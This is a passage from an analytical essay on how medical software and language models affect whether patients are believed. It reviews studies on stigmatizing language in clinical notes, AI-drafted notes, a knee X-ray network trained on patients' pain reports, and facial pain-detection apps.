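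The researchers should repeat the test with a dipstick in place of the AI. If clinicians discounted the patient's answer as much in favor of the dipstick, the cause would be clinicians' old preference for measurements over patients' reports. If they discounted it more in favor of the AI, the software would be having an additional effect. The Danish results suggest that they might well discount it less for the AI than for the dipstick.

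The researchers could check for prejudice by also varying the patient's sex, race or psychiatric history. Since the stated accuracy would be the same for every group, physicians could not defend a difference between groups by arguing that some patients are less reliable. But physicians might not believe the stated figures, so the researchers could ask them afterwards how accurate they thought each source was. The answers would help to show whether physicians had ignored the figures for one group of patients and accepted them for another.

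This design would still not capture what happened to Ruth, whose doctor never asked the relevant question. Another version could show physicians a risk score and a patient's brief denial, with a button that reveals the patient's explanation after a short delay. The researchers would compare how often physicians pressed the button after a high score, after a low score and with no score. If a high score made them less likely to press it, the tool would be displacing the patient's testimony before they had heard it. A high score might instead make them more curious and so more likely to press it.

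A urinary infection is a fairly easy test, since few doctors suspect patients of making one up. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with requests for opioids, where some patients have a reason to lie and a fair estimate of how often denials are true would be lower. Recruitment should be feasible, because Huang and colleagues attracted physicians from more than a fifth of Danish primary care clinics by paying each 500 kroner (about $78).

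The question can be studied with real patients in suicide prevention. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* covers 4,789 appointments between December 2019 and March 2020. Software newly flagged 161 of them for suicide risk, including 25 in which the patient had answered "not at all" to a question about suicidal thoughts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, published in 2025, describes a plan to introduce a risk model for behavioural health patients in three large American health systems. Under usual care there, the process may end when a patient denies such thoughts, although a clinician can continue.

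In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics start using a tool at different times, in random order. Researchers could calculate every patient's score from the beginning, even before clinicians could see it, and identify patients who denied suicidal thoughts but scored high. Comparing what happened to those seen before and after their clinic got access to the scores would show how much a score changes the response to a denial. The researchers would also have to record the type of response, because a clinician might ask the patient again or order a compulsory assessment without further discussion.

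## Do language models pick up doubt from medical notes?

Unlike most risk scores, a language model can use what earlier clinicians wrote about whether to believe the patient. Suppose a man sees a doctor on Monday about his knee, and the doctor writes that he "claims" the pain is no better. On Thursday he sees the doctor's colleague, whose software summarizes his record and suggests that he continue physiotherapy. She agrees without opening Monday's note. The first doctor's disbelief has then influenced her decision, although she doesn't know that anyone doubted the patient.

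Beach and colleagues found explicit doubt in fewer than one note in a hundred, but notes stay in the record for a long time. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (2026) points out that clinicians share notes and copy them forward, so several care teams may read the same phrase. A model may also read the whole record, while a busy doctor reads only the latest page. If 0.82% of notes contain doubt, distributed at random, a record of 50 notes has about a 34% chance of containing at least one. But doubt probably clusters in certain patients' records, in which case fewer records would contain any, and those patients would face it repeatedly.

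### Two versions of the same note

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested the middle step of this route, in which a model turns a note into advice. The team, which includes Beach and Saha, wrote notes about four imaginary patients, one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and a painful knee, one with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and one with widespread pain that might be fibromyalgia. For each patient they prepared a neutral note and 21 stigmatizing substitutions, seven for each of three kinds of language.

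| Kind of language | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "His symptoms have not improved since our last visit" | "He claims that his symptoms have not improved since our last visit" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Disparagement | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

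Each patient's note had 15 versions, all with the same vital signs and laboratory results. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven phrases of a single kind, and five contained a mixture of up to 21 phrases. The researchers then made 128 copies of every version, varying details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, made about 69,000 treatment decisions in total. Developers have since released newer models.

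For each note, the model chose one of four treatment options, which earned 0, 50 or 100 points.

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | A moderate dose of morphine or hydromorphone | A larger dose of hydromorphone |
| Obesity and knee pain | Continue the current plan | An MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon | Both |
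| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit him to remove excess fluid, or refer him for transplant evaluation | Both |
| Widespread pain | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for adjustments at work | Both |

All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the note was stigmatizing. A single stigmatizing sentence changed their decisions by a statistically significant amount, and treatment scores kept falling as the number of phrases rose to seven. Doubt lowered the scores most, followed by blame and disparagement. Qwen-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were affected most, and GLM-5.0 least.

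The patient with widespread pain lost the most, followed by the patients with obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that models have less evidence to use when no test can confirm an illness. This would fit the experience of patients with contested illnesses. But the options also differed between conditions, and declining to fill in a form is a different decision from choosing a weaker painkiller, so the ranking may partly reflect those differences.

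Statistical significance means less here than usual. The 128 copies of a note differ in little more than the patient's name and background, so the study effectively has four patients. The agreement among nine models from different companies, which all moved in the same direction, is more persuasive. The notes are also synthetic, and few real notes contain 21 such phrases, so the effect of a single sentence is the result most relevant to a clinic.

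### A model that ignores race can still pass on bias

Changing the patient's race, gender or age had far less effect on the models than changing the wording of the note. The comparison is a little uneven, because 21 altered phrases are a much bigger change to a note than a different name. Still, the result suggests that these models would do fairly well on the usual test for bias, which changes the patient's race and checks whether the advice stays the same.

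Such a test could miss an important source of bias, the wording of the notes. Clinicians express doubt more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. A model that ignored race but recommended less care when a note used the word "claims" would therefore recommend less care for Black patients on average. To detect this, a hospital would have to run the model on its own notes, as staff wrote them, and compare the advice for Black and White patients with similar illnesses.

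The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to a patient, such as how much they respect him and how likely they think he is to exaggerate discomfort. Every model gave more negative answers after the stigmatizing notes, for every condition. Blame had the largest effect on these answers and doubt the smallest, although doubt had affected treatment more than blame had. A doubting note could therefore reduce a patient's care without making the model's language about him noticeably more negative, so a clinician would be less likely to spot the problem.

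Huang, Zhou and colleagues go too far when they infer from the questionnaire that the model's underlying representation of the patient is "fundamentally compromised". If a note describes a patient as overusing oxycodone, a higher estimate of his risk of drug abuse may accurately reflect the note. Another item is about whether the clinician could be friends with the patient, and it is unclear what a language model's answer to that measures.

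### What the care score measures

A lower score is not necessarily a mistake, because more comprehensive care is not always better. An MRI scan and a surgical referral could lead to a knee operation that the man doesn't need. The patient with sickle cell disease is dozing and not wearing his oxygen mask, and too much hydromorphone could slow his breathing.

The score better measures how much the patient's requests count. In three of the four cases, the 100-point option is exactly what the patient asked for. The man with the painful knee wants a scan and a surgeon's opinion, the man with cirrhosis wants a hospital stay and a transplant evaluation, and the man with widespread pain wants pregabalin and help with his employer. Each request had less influence when the note presented it as suspicious or demanding. A doctor may have good reasons to refuse a scan, but those reasons should also apply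 to the polite version of the note.

This argument works only if the two versions contain the same facts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues say they changed only the framing, but some of their substitutions also changed the content. Running out of oxycodone early is a new and relevant fact. In the neutral note, the man with widespread pain hopes pregabalin will let him exercise, whereas in the stigmatizing note he refuses to try exercise unless he gets the drug. The neutral note also calls his frustration understandable, which is mildly supportive.

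Many of the doubting phrases, such as "claims", change only the tone, so differences in content probably don't explain the whole effect. But a few alter an examination finding, as when "poor effort" replaces "limited by discomfort". A cleaner experiment would keep only the substitutions that a second group of doctors judged not to change the facts.

### Can a colleague's doubt be evidence?

Even the word "claims" in a note might be informative, because the doctor who wrote it met the patient and may have noticed something that made his story hard to believe. If so, a model that gives his account a little less weight is using evidence.

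How much the word "claims" should lower a reader's belief in a patient's statement depends on the word's likelihood ratio. If doctors write "claims" twice as often about false statements as about true ones, the word should double the odds that the statement is false. If they write it equally often about both, it should change nothing, and if it makes the next reader doubt the patient, it passes on a credibility deficit. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio, since the large studies of medical notes did not check whether the patients were right. Without it, neither a model nor a doctor has a sound basis for deciding how far to adjust.

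Some notes give the reason for the doubt. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*, a study of patients' records, quotes a note about a survivor of violence who stated that he could not lift his right arm. The writer added that the patient had used both arms to pull himself up in bed several times earlier that day. The study rightly counts this as questioning his credibility, but the next clinician should also know what was observed. She can ask him about it, and he may answer that the arm has got worse since then. If the note had read only "claims he cannot lift his right arm", she would have learned of the doubt but not the reason for it, and would not know what to ask.

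### Do human readers react in the same way?

In the best-known experiment on human readers, *Do Words Matter?* (Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, 2018), 413 medical students and residents read one of two notes about a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. Those who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes towards him, and the residents among them chose less intensive treatment for his pain. Some differences between the notes were slight. *Beyond Words*, a paper on medical education, suggests that teachers show students that he arrives "with 10/10 pain" in one note and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in the other.

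*Artificial Intolerance* borrows from this experiment. Its sickle cell patient is twenty years older, but his stigmatizing note includes a sentence from the original note, "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" (quoted in Indiana University's *Words Matter*, 2023). People and models have therefore responded to much the same text, and in the same direction. However, the original note has been public for eight years, usually with an explanation of what is wrong with it, and both may be in the models' training data. That could be one reason the sickle cell patient's treatment scores fell least, though Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that standard protocols for treating his pain limited the drop.

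More recent experiments on people have found smaller or less consistent effects. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, randomly gave 366 medical students a neutral or stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatments, but the wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices. The study scored treatments by their expected effectiveness, so it didn't assume that more treatment is better. Students who had learnt more about addiction also chose better treatments, although their attitudes to such patients were no more positive.

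In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) studied handoffs, the spoken summaries clinicians give when they pass patients on to a colleague. They played 169 trainees recordings based on real handoffs, with the biased language either left in or removed. Trainees were worse at remembering a key clinical fact after hearing language that expressed blame (77% got it right, against 93% after the neutral version). Language that expressed doubt did not worsen recall (98% got it right, against 93% after the neutral version), and that difference could easily be chance.

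Doubt worsened the trainees' attitudes to a man who reported severe pain from bunions. But the doubting handoff also mentioned that tapping his foot did not hurt him when he was looking away, which is a reason for doubt as well as an expression of it. In the other doubting handoff, a clinician thought that a 14-year-old might not be having a severe allergic reaction because he was such an anxious boy. This had no effect on the trainees' attitudes. The study did not examine how they would have treated him, which matters more in an emergency. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) warns that a language model might likewise favour a psychological explanation if its instructions mention that a patient is anxious.

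### Are the models worse than people?

*Artificial Intolerance* concludes that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. The evidence supports "inherit" reasonably well, at least in the sense that models and people shift in the same direction. It doesn't support "exacerbate", because no clinicians took part in the study.

Comparing its effect sizes with those from human experiments would be misleading. A common measure of effect size is the share of the variation in scores that the wording explains. Suppose stigmatizing language lowers the average score by 10 points for both students and a model. Students often disagree, so their scores might have a standard deviation of 40 points within each group, and the wording would explain about 1.5% of the variation. The model gives similar answers to nearly identical notes, so its standard deviation might be only 5 points, and the wording would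 explain 50%, even though the average drop is the same 10 points.

A fair comparison would give clinicians and models the same notes and the same treatment options, then compare the average change. Even if both were equally biased, the models could do more damage because they can spread one mistake across many patients, as Pozzi said of opioid scores.

*Artificial Intolerance* did not test whether the model's advice affects clinicians. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, physicians were much less likely to change their minds when the AI advised against treatment than when it advised in favour, which might limit the harm. But a doctor who reads "claims" in the note and then sees cautious advice from the model may count the same doubt twice.

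### Attempts to correct the models

For each condition, Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had done worst. They first increased the model's reasoning effort, so that it worked through intermediate steps before choosing a treatment. This reduced the effect of the stigmatizing language, but the scores still fell as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose. For the patient with cirrhosis, the extra reasoning barely helped when the number of phrases was highest.

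In the main experiment, the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the main results may exaggerate the bias of a model that a hospital runs with reasoning on. The researchers did not test reasoning on the less affected models, and it is unclear how much it would help them.

For the second remedy, the model rewrote the note in neutral language and then decided from that version. This helped less than extra reasoning did. Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them.

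Other studies suggest that models can learn to recognise stigmatizing language. In *Detecting Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes with Large Language Models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples from intensive care, and it classified notes from a separate dataset with 97.9% accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading here, because if only 2% of the notes were stigmatizing, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026), performance depends heavily on a model's size and settings. A hospital could use a specially trained model to rewrite notes before another model uses them to give advice. Huang, Zhou and colleagues consider adding a second model largely impractical, but they don't show that it would cost too much or take too long.

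Another, simpler explanation for why rewriting failed is that the stigmatizing note leaves out information that the neutral note includes. In the neutral note, the man with sickle cell disease had trouble getting to an appointment because he now has to push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the wheelchair but does not connect it with the appointment, for which he "no-showed". The researchers told the model to add nothing that was not in the original, which is a sensible rule for medical records. Even a perfect editor could only change "no-showed" to "missed", and could not restore his reason without someone asking him for it.

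Telling a model to disregard tone could also go wrong. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models become less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words. One of the prompts it tested tells the model to "ignore how the patient describes their symptoms" and focus on objective facts, test results and medical history. This is meant to stop a patient's vocabulary from counting against her. But a model that followed the instruction literally would have very little evidence about a woman with fibromyalgia, because most of the evidence is her own description.

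Prompts seem to work better at changing the words that models produce. Mass General Brigham reported in 2025 that more than 35% of models' answers about alcohol and drug conditions contained stigmatizing words, and that carefully written prompts reduced this substantially. A model that avoids such words could still recommend less care for a patient whose notes contain them.

### Notes that software drafts from a recording

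Language models now write medical notes as well as read them. In many clinics, software records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. This might keep some of doctors' doubts about patients out of medical records, because the software can only work from what people said in the room, and doctors rarely tell patients that they don't believe them.

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial products with the versions that clinicians edited and signed at outpatient clinics in California. They searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 words and phrases. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions.

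| Where a listed term appeared | Sections | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| In neither version | 48,016 | 72.4% |
| In both versions | 11,836 | 17.9% |
| Only in the clinician's version | 4,074 | 6.1% |
| Only in the draft | 2,371 | 3.6% |

The word matches are weak evidence that more than a fifth of the drafts stigmatized the patient, or that doctors made matters worse, because some of the listed words are often neutral. "Control" and "believes" together account for 52% of all the matches in the drafts, and the method would count "Her blood pressure is under control" and "she believes the cough began in May". The list also includes "failure", which doctors often write after "heart" or "kidney", and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease that drinking does not cause. Zhou, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not capture context.

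Researchers do not agree on which terms belong on a list of stigmatizing language. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists with 321 different terms between them. Only 45 terms appeared on more than one list, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" appeared on all four. This disagreement helps explain why one study can find stigmatizing language in 2.5% of notes and another, cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, in up to 59.1%.

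"Control" and "believes" became slightly less common after editing, so they cannot explain the overall increase. "States" rose from 360 uses to 1,674, and "apparently", which was not among the thirty most common terms in the drafts, was used 1,148 times after editing. "Apparently" sounds more sceptical than "states", which often implies no doubt. Clinicians also added "adamant", "unreliable" and "poor historian", but only 36 times in total, or about once in every 1,800 sections.

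Editing therefore made the notes read more like ordinary doctors' notes, with a little more distance from what the patient said. The study cannot show whether the software reduces doubt overall, because it did not include notes from before the clinics adopted it. It also left out 32,034 pairs, about a third of the original total, in which the clinician's version was empty. If clinicians had rejected the worst drafts, the remaining ones would make the software look better than it is.

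Patients in the United States can read these notes too, under a federal rule that took effect in April 2021. Boston University's *Among Pregnant Patients With Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2026) reports that such language made surveyed women with a history of both pregnancy and addiction less willing to engage in care. A sceptical phrase can therefore stop a patient from giving the doctor another account, even if no colleague or model reads the note.

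### What the drafts leave out

A draft can avoid every word on the list and still fail the patient by leaving out something important she said. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her pelvic pain is so bad that she has stopped picking up her daughter, and the software writes "reports moderate pelvic pain". The sentence is polite, but it omits the detail that showed how severe the pain was, so the next doctor or model to use the note won't have it.

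There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens. Zhou, Guo and colleagues cite a study of simulated appointments in which the transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per note. Of these, 19.5% carried over into the note, an average of nearly three per note. The figures don't show how many of the errors were omissions, or whether the software lost more of what patients said than of what doctors said.

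*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a scale for rating language models' summaries of medical notes, with one item for thoroughness and another for stigmatizing language. Physicians used it to rate summaries of 200 patients' notes. The summaries cut a typical 3,000 words to about 330, and physicians tended to rate summaries of longer notes as less thorough (a correlation of −0.31). Summaries may therefore leave out the most for patients with long and complicated histories. However, the models are now old, and the researchers told them to make mistakes in many of the summaries to test the scale, so the ratings do not show how often a hospital's software would omit something.

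The physicians also compared each summary with the notes, not with the patient's own account. If the original doctor had left out the daughter, a summary without her would still count as thorough.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues propose tracing stigmatizing words from the recording through the transcript and draft to the signed note. Researchers could trace patients' statements in the same way, by asking each patient after the appointment what she had most wanted the doctor to know and looking for it at every stage. This would show whether the clinician cut it from the draft before signing the note, or whether it was missing from the recording because the patient never got to say it.

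## Can a tool make patients more likely to be believed?

In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, report much more pain than White patients. Most of the gap remained when researchers compared patients whose X-rays showed the same grade of damage. This seemed to mean that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation, but that follows only if the grade reflects every source of pain in the knee. A doctor who accepts the explanation may offer a patient help with stress when she needs treatment for her knee.

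The standard grade, Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in White British populations. The philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, discuss a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues that looked for what the grade might miss. The researchers trained software to predict how much pain patients reported from their X-rays alone.

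### Pain that the standard grade misses

The data came from 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They had X-rays up to five times over four years, and each time answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The answers gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were White.

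The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on X-rays from 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Training adjusted the network to make this error as small as possible:

error = (reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on 19 X-ray findings)

Radiologists had recorded the 19 findings, which included bony spurs and the grade itself, and λ set how much the findings counted. The findings helped the network learn which features of a knee matter medically, but it was trained mainly to predict the patient's own score.

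The researchers then measured the racial gap among patients with equally severe damage:

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains after allowing for severity. It was calculated twice, first with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and then with the network's prediction.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the gap accounted for (95% confidence interval) |
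|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The network also accounted for more of the gap than the grade did, both between richer and poorer patients (32% versus 16%) and between patients with and without a college degree (30% versus 8%).

The knee network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone, and also among the other patients alone, where recognising race would not help. So it probably did not just learn to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. The comparison is useful because medical image software does take shortcuts of this kind. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on the problem, cites software that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although a drain shows only that a doctor has already treated one.

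The researchers also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learnt from those examples that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for about 4.9 times as much, which the researchers attribute to the diversity of the examples. But some of that improvement could come from the networks learning that Black patients report more pain, so the lower figure is the safer estimate of what the knee itself explains.

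Some of the pain that earlier studies attributed to patients' life circumstances therefore seems to come from their knees. A doctor who told a Black patient that her X-ray did not explain her pain may have read the grade correctly and still been wrong. The rest of the gap could come from outside the knee, or from damage that the network cannot detect in an X-ray. Grote and Keeling point out that the study offers no causal explanation, and the researchers admit that they do not know which features of the knee the network uses. Without knowing this, a surgeon can tell a patient that knees like hers tend to hurt, but not what is wrong with her knee.

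The network is also much better at explaining a difference between groups than at predicting one person's pain. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, while the grade accounted for 10%. Its predictions would therefore typically miss by about 15 points, compared with about 16 if every patient were assigned the average score. If a woman reports severe pain and the network predicts mild pain, the prediction is hardly any reason to doubt her.

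### Would more patients get treatment?

Black patients in the study had lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients (odds ratio 0.78) and higher odds of taking opioids (2.17). The researchers simulated a rule that made a knee potentially eligible for replacement if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray showed severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The researchers kept the total number of knees classed as "severe" the same, so the network changed only which knees were in that group.

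The researchers call this analysis speculative. They did not observe surgeons making decisions, and no patient had an operation because of the network. Formal guidelines require only some visible damage, not a particular grade, so some of these patients may already have qualified. No trial had specifically shown that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. The simulation therefore shows who might get higher priority for surgery, but not whether surgery would relieve their pain.

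Surgeons might also respond to the same score differently for different patients. Grote and Keeling cite a criminal justice experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who saw risk scores judged Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in medicine, but if surgeons behaved this way, a high knee score would help a Black patient less than it should. They conclude that fairness should be judged by the final decision, not the software's output alone. They would therefore allow software that works better for disadvantaged patients, provided the resulting diagnoses and treatments are fair.

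Pierson and colleagues asked for tests on independent groups of patients. There still seems to be no published test of their network outside the original data, and no report of a clinic using it. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict pain and other symptoms from more than 50,000 knee X-rays, but the X-rays came from the same research project. The closest thing to an outside test is in the original study, where the researchers trained the network on data from four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This is encouraging, although all five sites belonged to one project.

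A newer study, *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026), supports the suspicion that surgery depends more on the X-ray than on the pain. It sorted 20,030 patients of a large American health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. The table leaves out the third group, who were younger and had milder disease.

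| | Worst X-rays | Worst pain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Typical pain (0 to 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Black patients | 29% | 54% |
| Knee replacement within three years | 28% | 18% |

The patients in the most pain were less likely to have surgery, and more than half of them were Black. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had no information about patients' insurance or preferences, and some patients may have turned down surgery. The researchers also did not test the pain network, so their study is not a replication.

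### Whose word the software learns from

The knee network differs from most medical image software mainly in its training label, which is the patient's own pain score. As a check, Pierson and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade instead, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade. A network that reproduces the grade this closely will also miss most of what the grade misses, even if it is trained on more X-rays.

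Suppose a woman has severe pain, but a radiologist gives her knee a grade of 1 and a surgeon declines to operate. The software will learn different things from her case depending on which label the developers choose.

| Training label | What the software learns from her X-ray |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's grade | Knees like this have little damage |
| Whether she had surgery | Knees like this do not lead to surgery |
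| Her pain score | Knees like this can hurt badly |

With either of the first two labels, her report has no effect on the training, even if hundreds of patients with similar knees describe the same pain. With the third label, a difference between her report and the prediction counts as the software's error, and training changes the software to reduce it. By choosing the label, the developers decide before any patient arrives whether to treat patients' reports as truth or as noise.

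*Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning*, published in 2026, describes a model that uses surgery as its label. This is reasonable for forecasting who will have a knee replacement, but the forecast should not be read as a measure of who needs one, because surgery labels, like the endometriosis diagnoses, can reflect past disbelief of patients. Other researchers have used patients' reports as the label. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, a 2025 review, describes models by Guan and colleagues that predict whose pain will get noticeably worse over four years.

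Training on patients' reports will not work everywhere. The people in the knee study had little reason to exaggerate, since their answers went to researchers and did not decide their treatment. Developers of an opioid risk score could not assume that patients who deny misuse have as little reason to give a false answer.

Honest reports can be misleading too. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, note that men routinely report less pain than women in studies, and that this may partly reflect an expectation that men should endure pain. If men with badly damaged knees understate their pain, software trained on their reports will underestimate how much such knees hurt. Testing would not reveal the error, because the pain scores used to check the software would be understated in the same way.

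*Assessing Pain Research*, a 2022 review, calls the knee result "rather uncommon" in machine learning, which more often risks preserving or widening disparities. The choice of label helps explain why, since hospitals routinely record grades, diagnoses and operations, but the knee researchers could use pain scores only because an earlier project had asked thousands of people the same questions year after year.

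### Reading pain from a face

Some patients cannot report their pain, including newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia. People in pain tend to lower their brows, tighten the muscles around their eyes, wrinkle their noses and open their mouths. Trained observers take about 100 minutes to code these movements in one minute of video, whereas software can code them almost immediately.

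*Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) studied PainChek, a phone app that Australian care homes use. The app analyses a resident's face for nine movements, and a member of staff answers 33 yes-or-no questions about things like groaning, restlessness and injuries. Each detected movement or "yes" adds a point. The app rates a total of 6 or less as no pain and 16 or more as severe pain. The study covered 22,194 assessments of 3,144 people with dementia.

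These residents could not reliably describe their pain, so the app's developers checked its scores against the Abbey Pain Scale instead of the residents' own reports. Staff fill in that scale by observing the resident, and the developers chose the app's cut-off points to agree with it. The app therefore approximates a careful observer, who can also be wrong, but it is still useful for a resident who would otherwise get no assessment. It is less clear how much the camera adds, since facial expressions account for at most 9 of the 42 points.

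Much of the research on automated pain assessment has the same limitation. Prkachin and Hammal report that most developers have used observers' codes of facial movements as the correct answer, and that only four studies had tried to predict what patients themselves reported. A program can match those codes very well and still miss pain that does not show. Programs can also fail to match the codes. In one early study, software detected pain in 82% of the video frames that observers had coded as showing it, but also in 30% of the frames they had coded as showing none.

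The evidence also comes from few people. By 2019, about 41% of the published research had used one collection of videos, which shows 25 people with shoulder pain. A second collection shows 87 people exposed to painful heat and labels their pain by the temperature. El Othmani and Naouali (2026) still rely on both in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*. They trained their system on 50,000 computer-generated examples, partly to avoid recording more vulnerable people in pain. They also report that earlier systems became much less accurate when trained on one collection and tested on another, so such software may also be less accurate in unfamiliar hospitals.

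Researchers generally treat self-report as the standard measure of pain for people who can give it. PainChek's makers follow this rule. Trainers told staff not to use the app on anyone who could reliably report their own pain, and to check this by asking a simple question such as "Do you have any pain, aching or soreness?"

This is a good rule, but it relies on staff to judge who is reliable. A woman with moderate dementia may not remember whether her hip hurt yesterday but still know that it hurts now. If the app gives her a score of 5, which means "no pain", a carer who assumes that her dementia makes her unreliable about everything might believe the app over her. Her still face would be poor evidence that she is not in pain. Even in assessments that the app rated as severe pain, the most common facial movement, tightening of the eyelids, appeared only 48.6% of the time. Prkachin and Hammal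 likewise warn that many people in pain show no sign of it, so nobody should conclude from a lack of expression that someone is not in pain.

A more worrying use would be to catch patients who are faking. In one experiment, people either held an arm in ice-water or pretended to be in pain. Software told the two apart 88% of the time, while untrained observers did no better than chance. But if 5% of a clinic's patients were faking, and its software was right about 88% of fakers and 88% of genuine patients, then out of 1,000 patients it would correctly flag 44 as faking and wrongly flag 114. Accuracy in a clinic would probably be lower, since most patients' pain isn't caused by ice-water. Prkachin and Hammal consider the differences between real and faked expressions small, and think that legal uses of such software would be open to abuse and unlikely to prove anything.

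If developers validate a tool against what patients say, every disagreement counts as the tool's mistake, so the results cannot show that the tool is right when it overrules a patient who can speak. Software trained on honest volunteers might in principle detect dishonest patients, but this would need its own test with people who had a real reason to exaggerate. The tool would still have to work for honest people whose faces show nothing.

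### Patients who bring AI advice to the doctor

Patients can also use AI themselves. A woman who tells a chatbot that a short walk leaves her exhausted for three days may learn that doctors call this post-exertional malaise and that it is typical of chronic fatigue syndrome. If she lacked the words that doctors recognise, learning the term could help to remedy a hermeneutical injustice. But the chatbot's answer gives the doctor little new reason to believe that she is exhausted, because the chatbot has no information about her beyond what she typed. The doctor could even believe her less if they suspect that she got her symptoms from the chatbot.

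One survey suggests that doctors usually respond well when patients discuss AI information about symptoms with them. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) asked 524 American adults how their doctor had reacted to such a discussion.

| Doctor's reaction | Share |
|---|---:|
| Collaborative or positive | 58.2% |
| Neutral or indifferent | 24.4% |
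| Dismissive | 5.7% |
| Defensive | 2.7% |
| None of these | 9.0% |

These figures are probably too favourable, or at least hard to interpret. The question was worded as if everyone had had such a conversation, and Kirchberger does not appear to have checked. All 524 people answered, so some may have been imagining how their doctor would react. The sample came from a commercial online panel in which about two thirds of people were men, only 4.4% were under 30, and many had high incomes. Kirchberger did not ask about race, so the survey cannot show whether doctors respond as favourably to Black patients.

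A doctor may also reply collaboratively without believing the patient. The survey's example of a positive reaction, "That's interesting, let's review this together", could come from a doctor who takes the patient seriously or from one who is more interested in the chatbot. A better survey would include questions about what the patient had said before she mentioned AI and whether the doctor's response changed afterwards.

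### Is borrowed credibility enough?

Suppose a surgeon doubts a Black woman's account of her knee pain, sees a high score from software like the knee network, and offers her an operation. She may be very glad of the offer, but one objection to calling this a remedy for testimonial injustice is that the surgeon trusts the score and still does not believe her. The surgeons who used curare likewise came to believe a colleague, not their patients. Grote and Keeling's standard would not capture this objection, because the standard concerns whether the final decision is fair, and the decision here may be exactly right.

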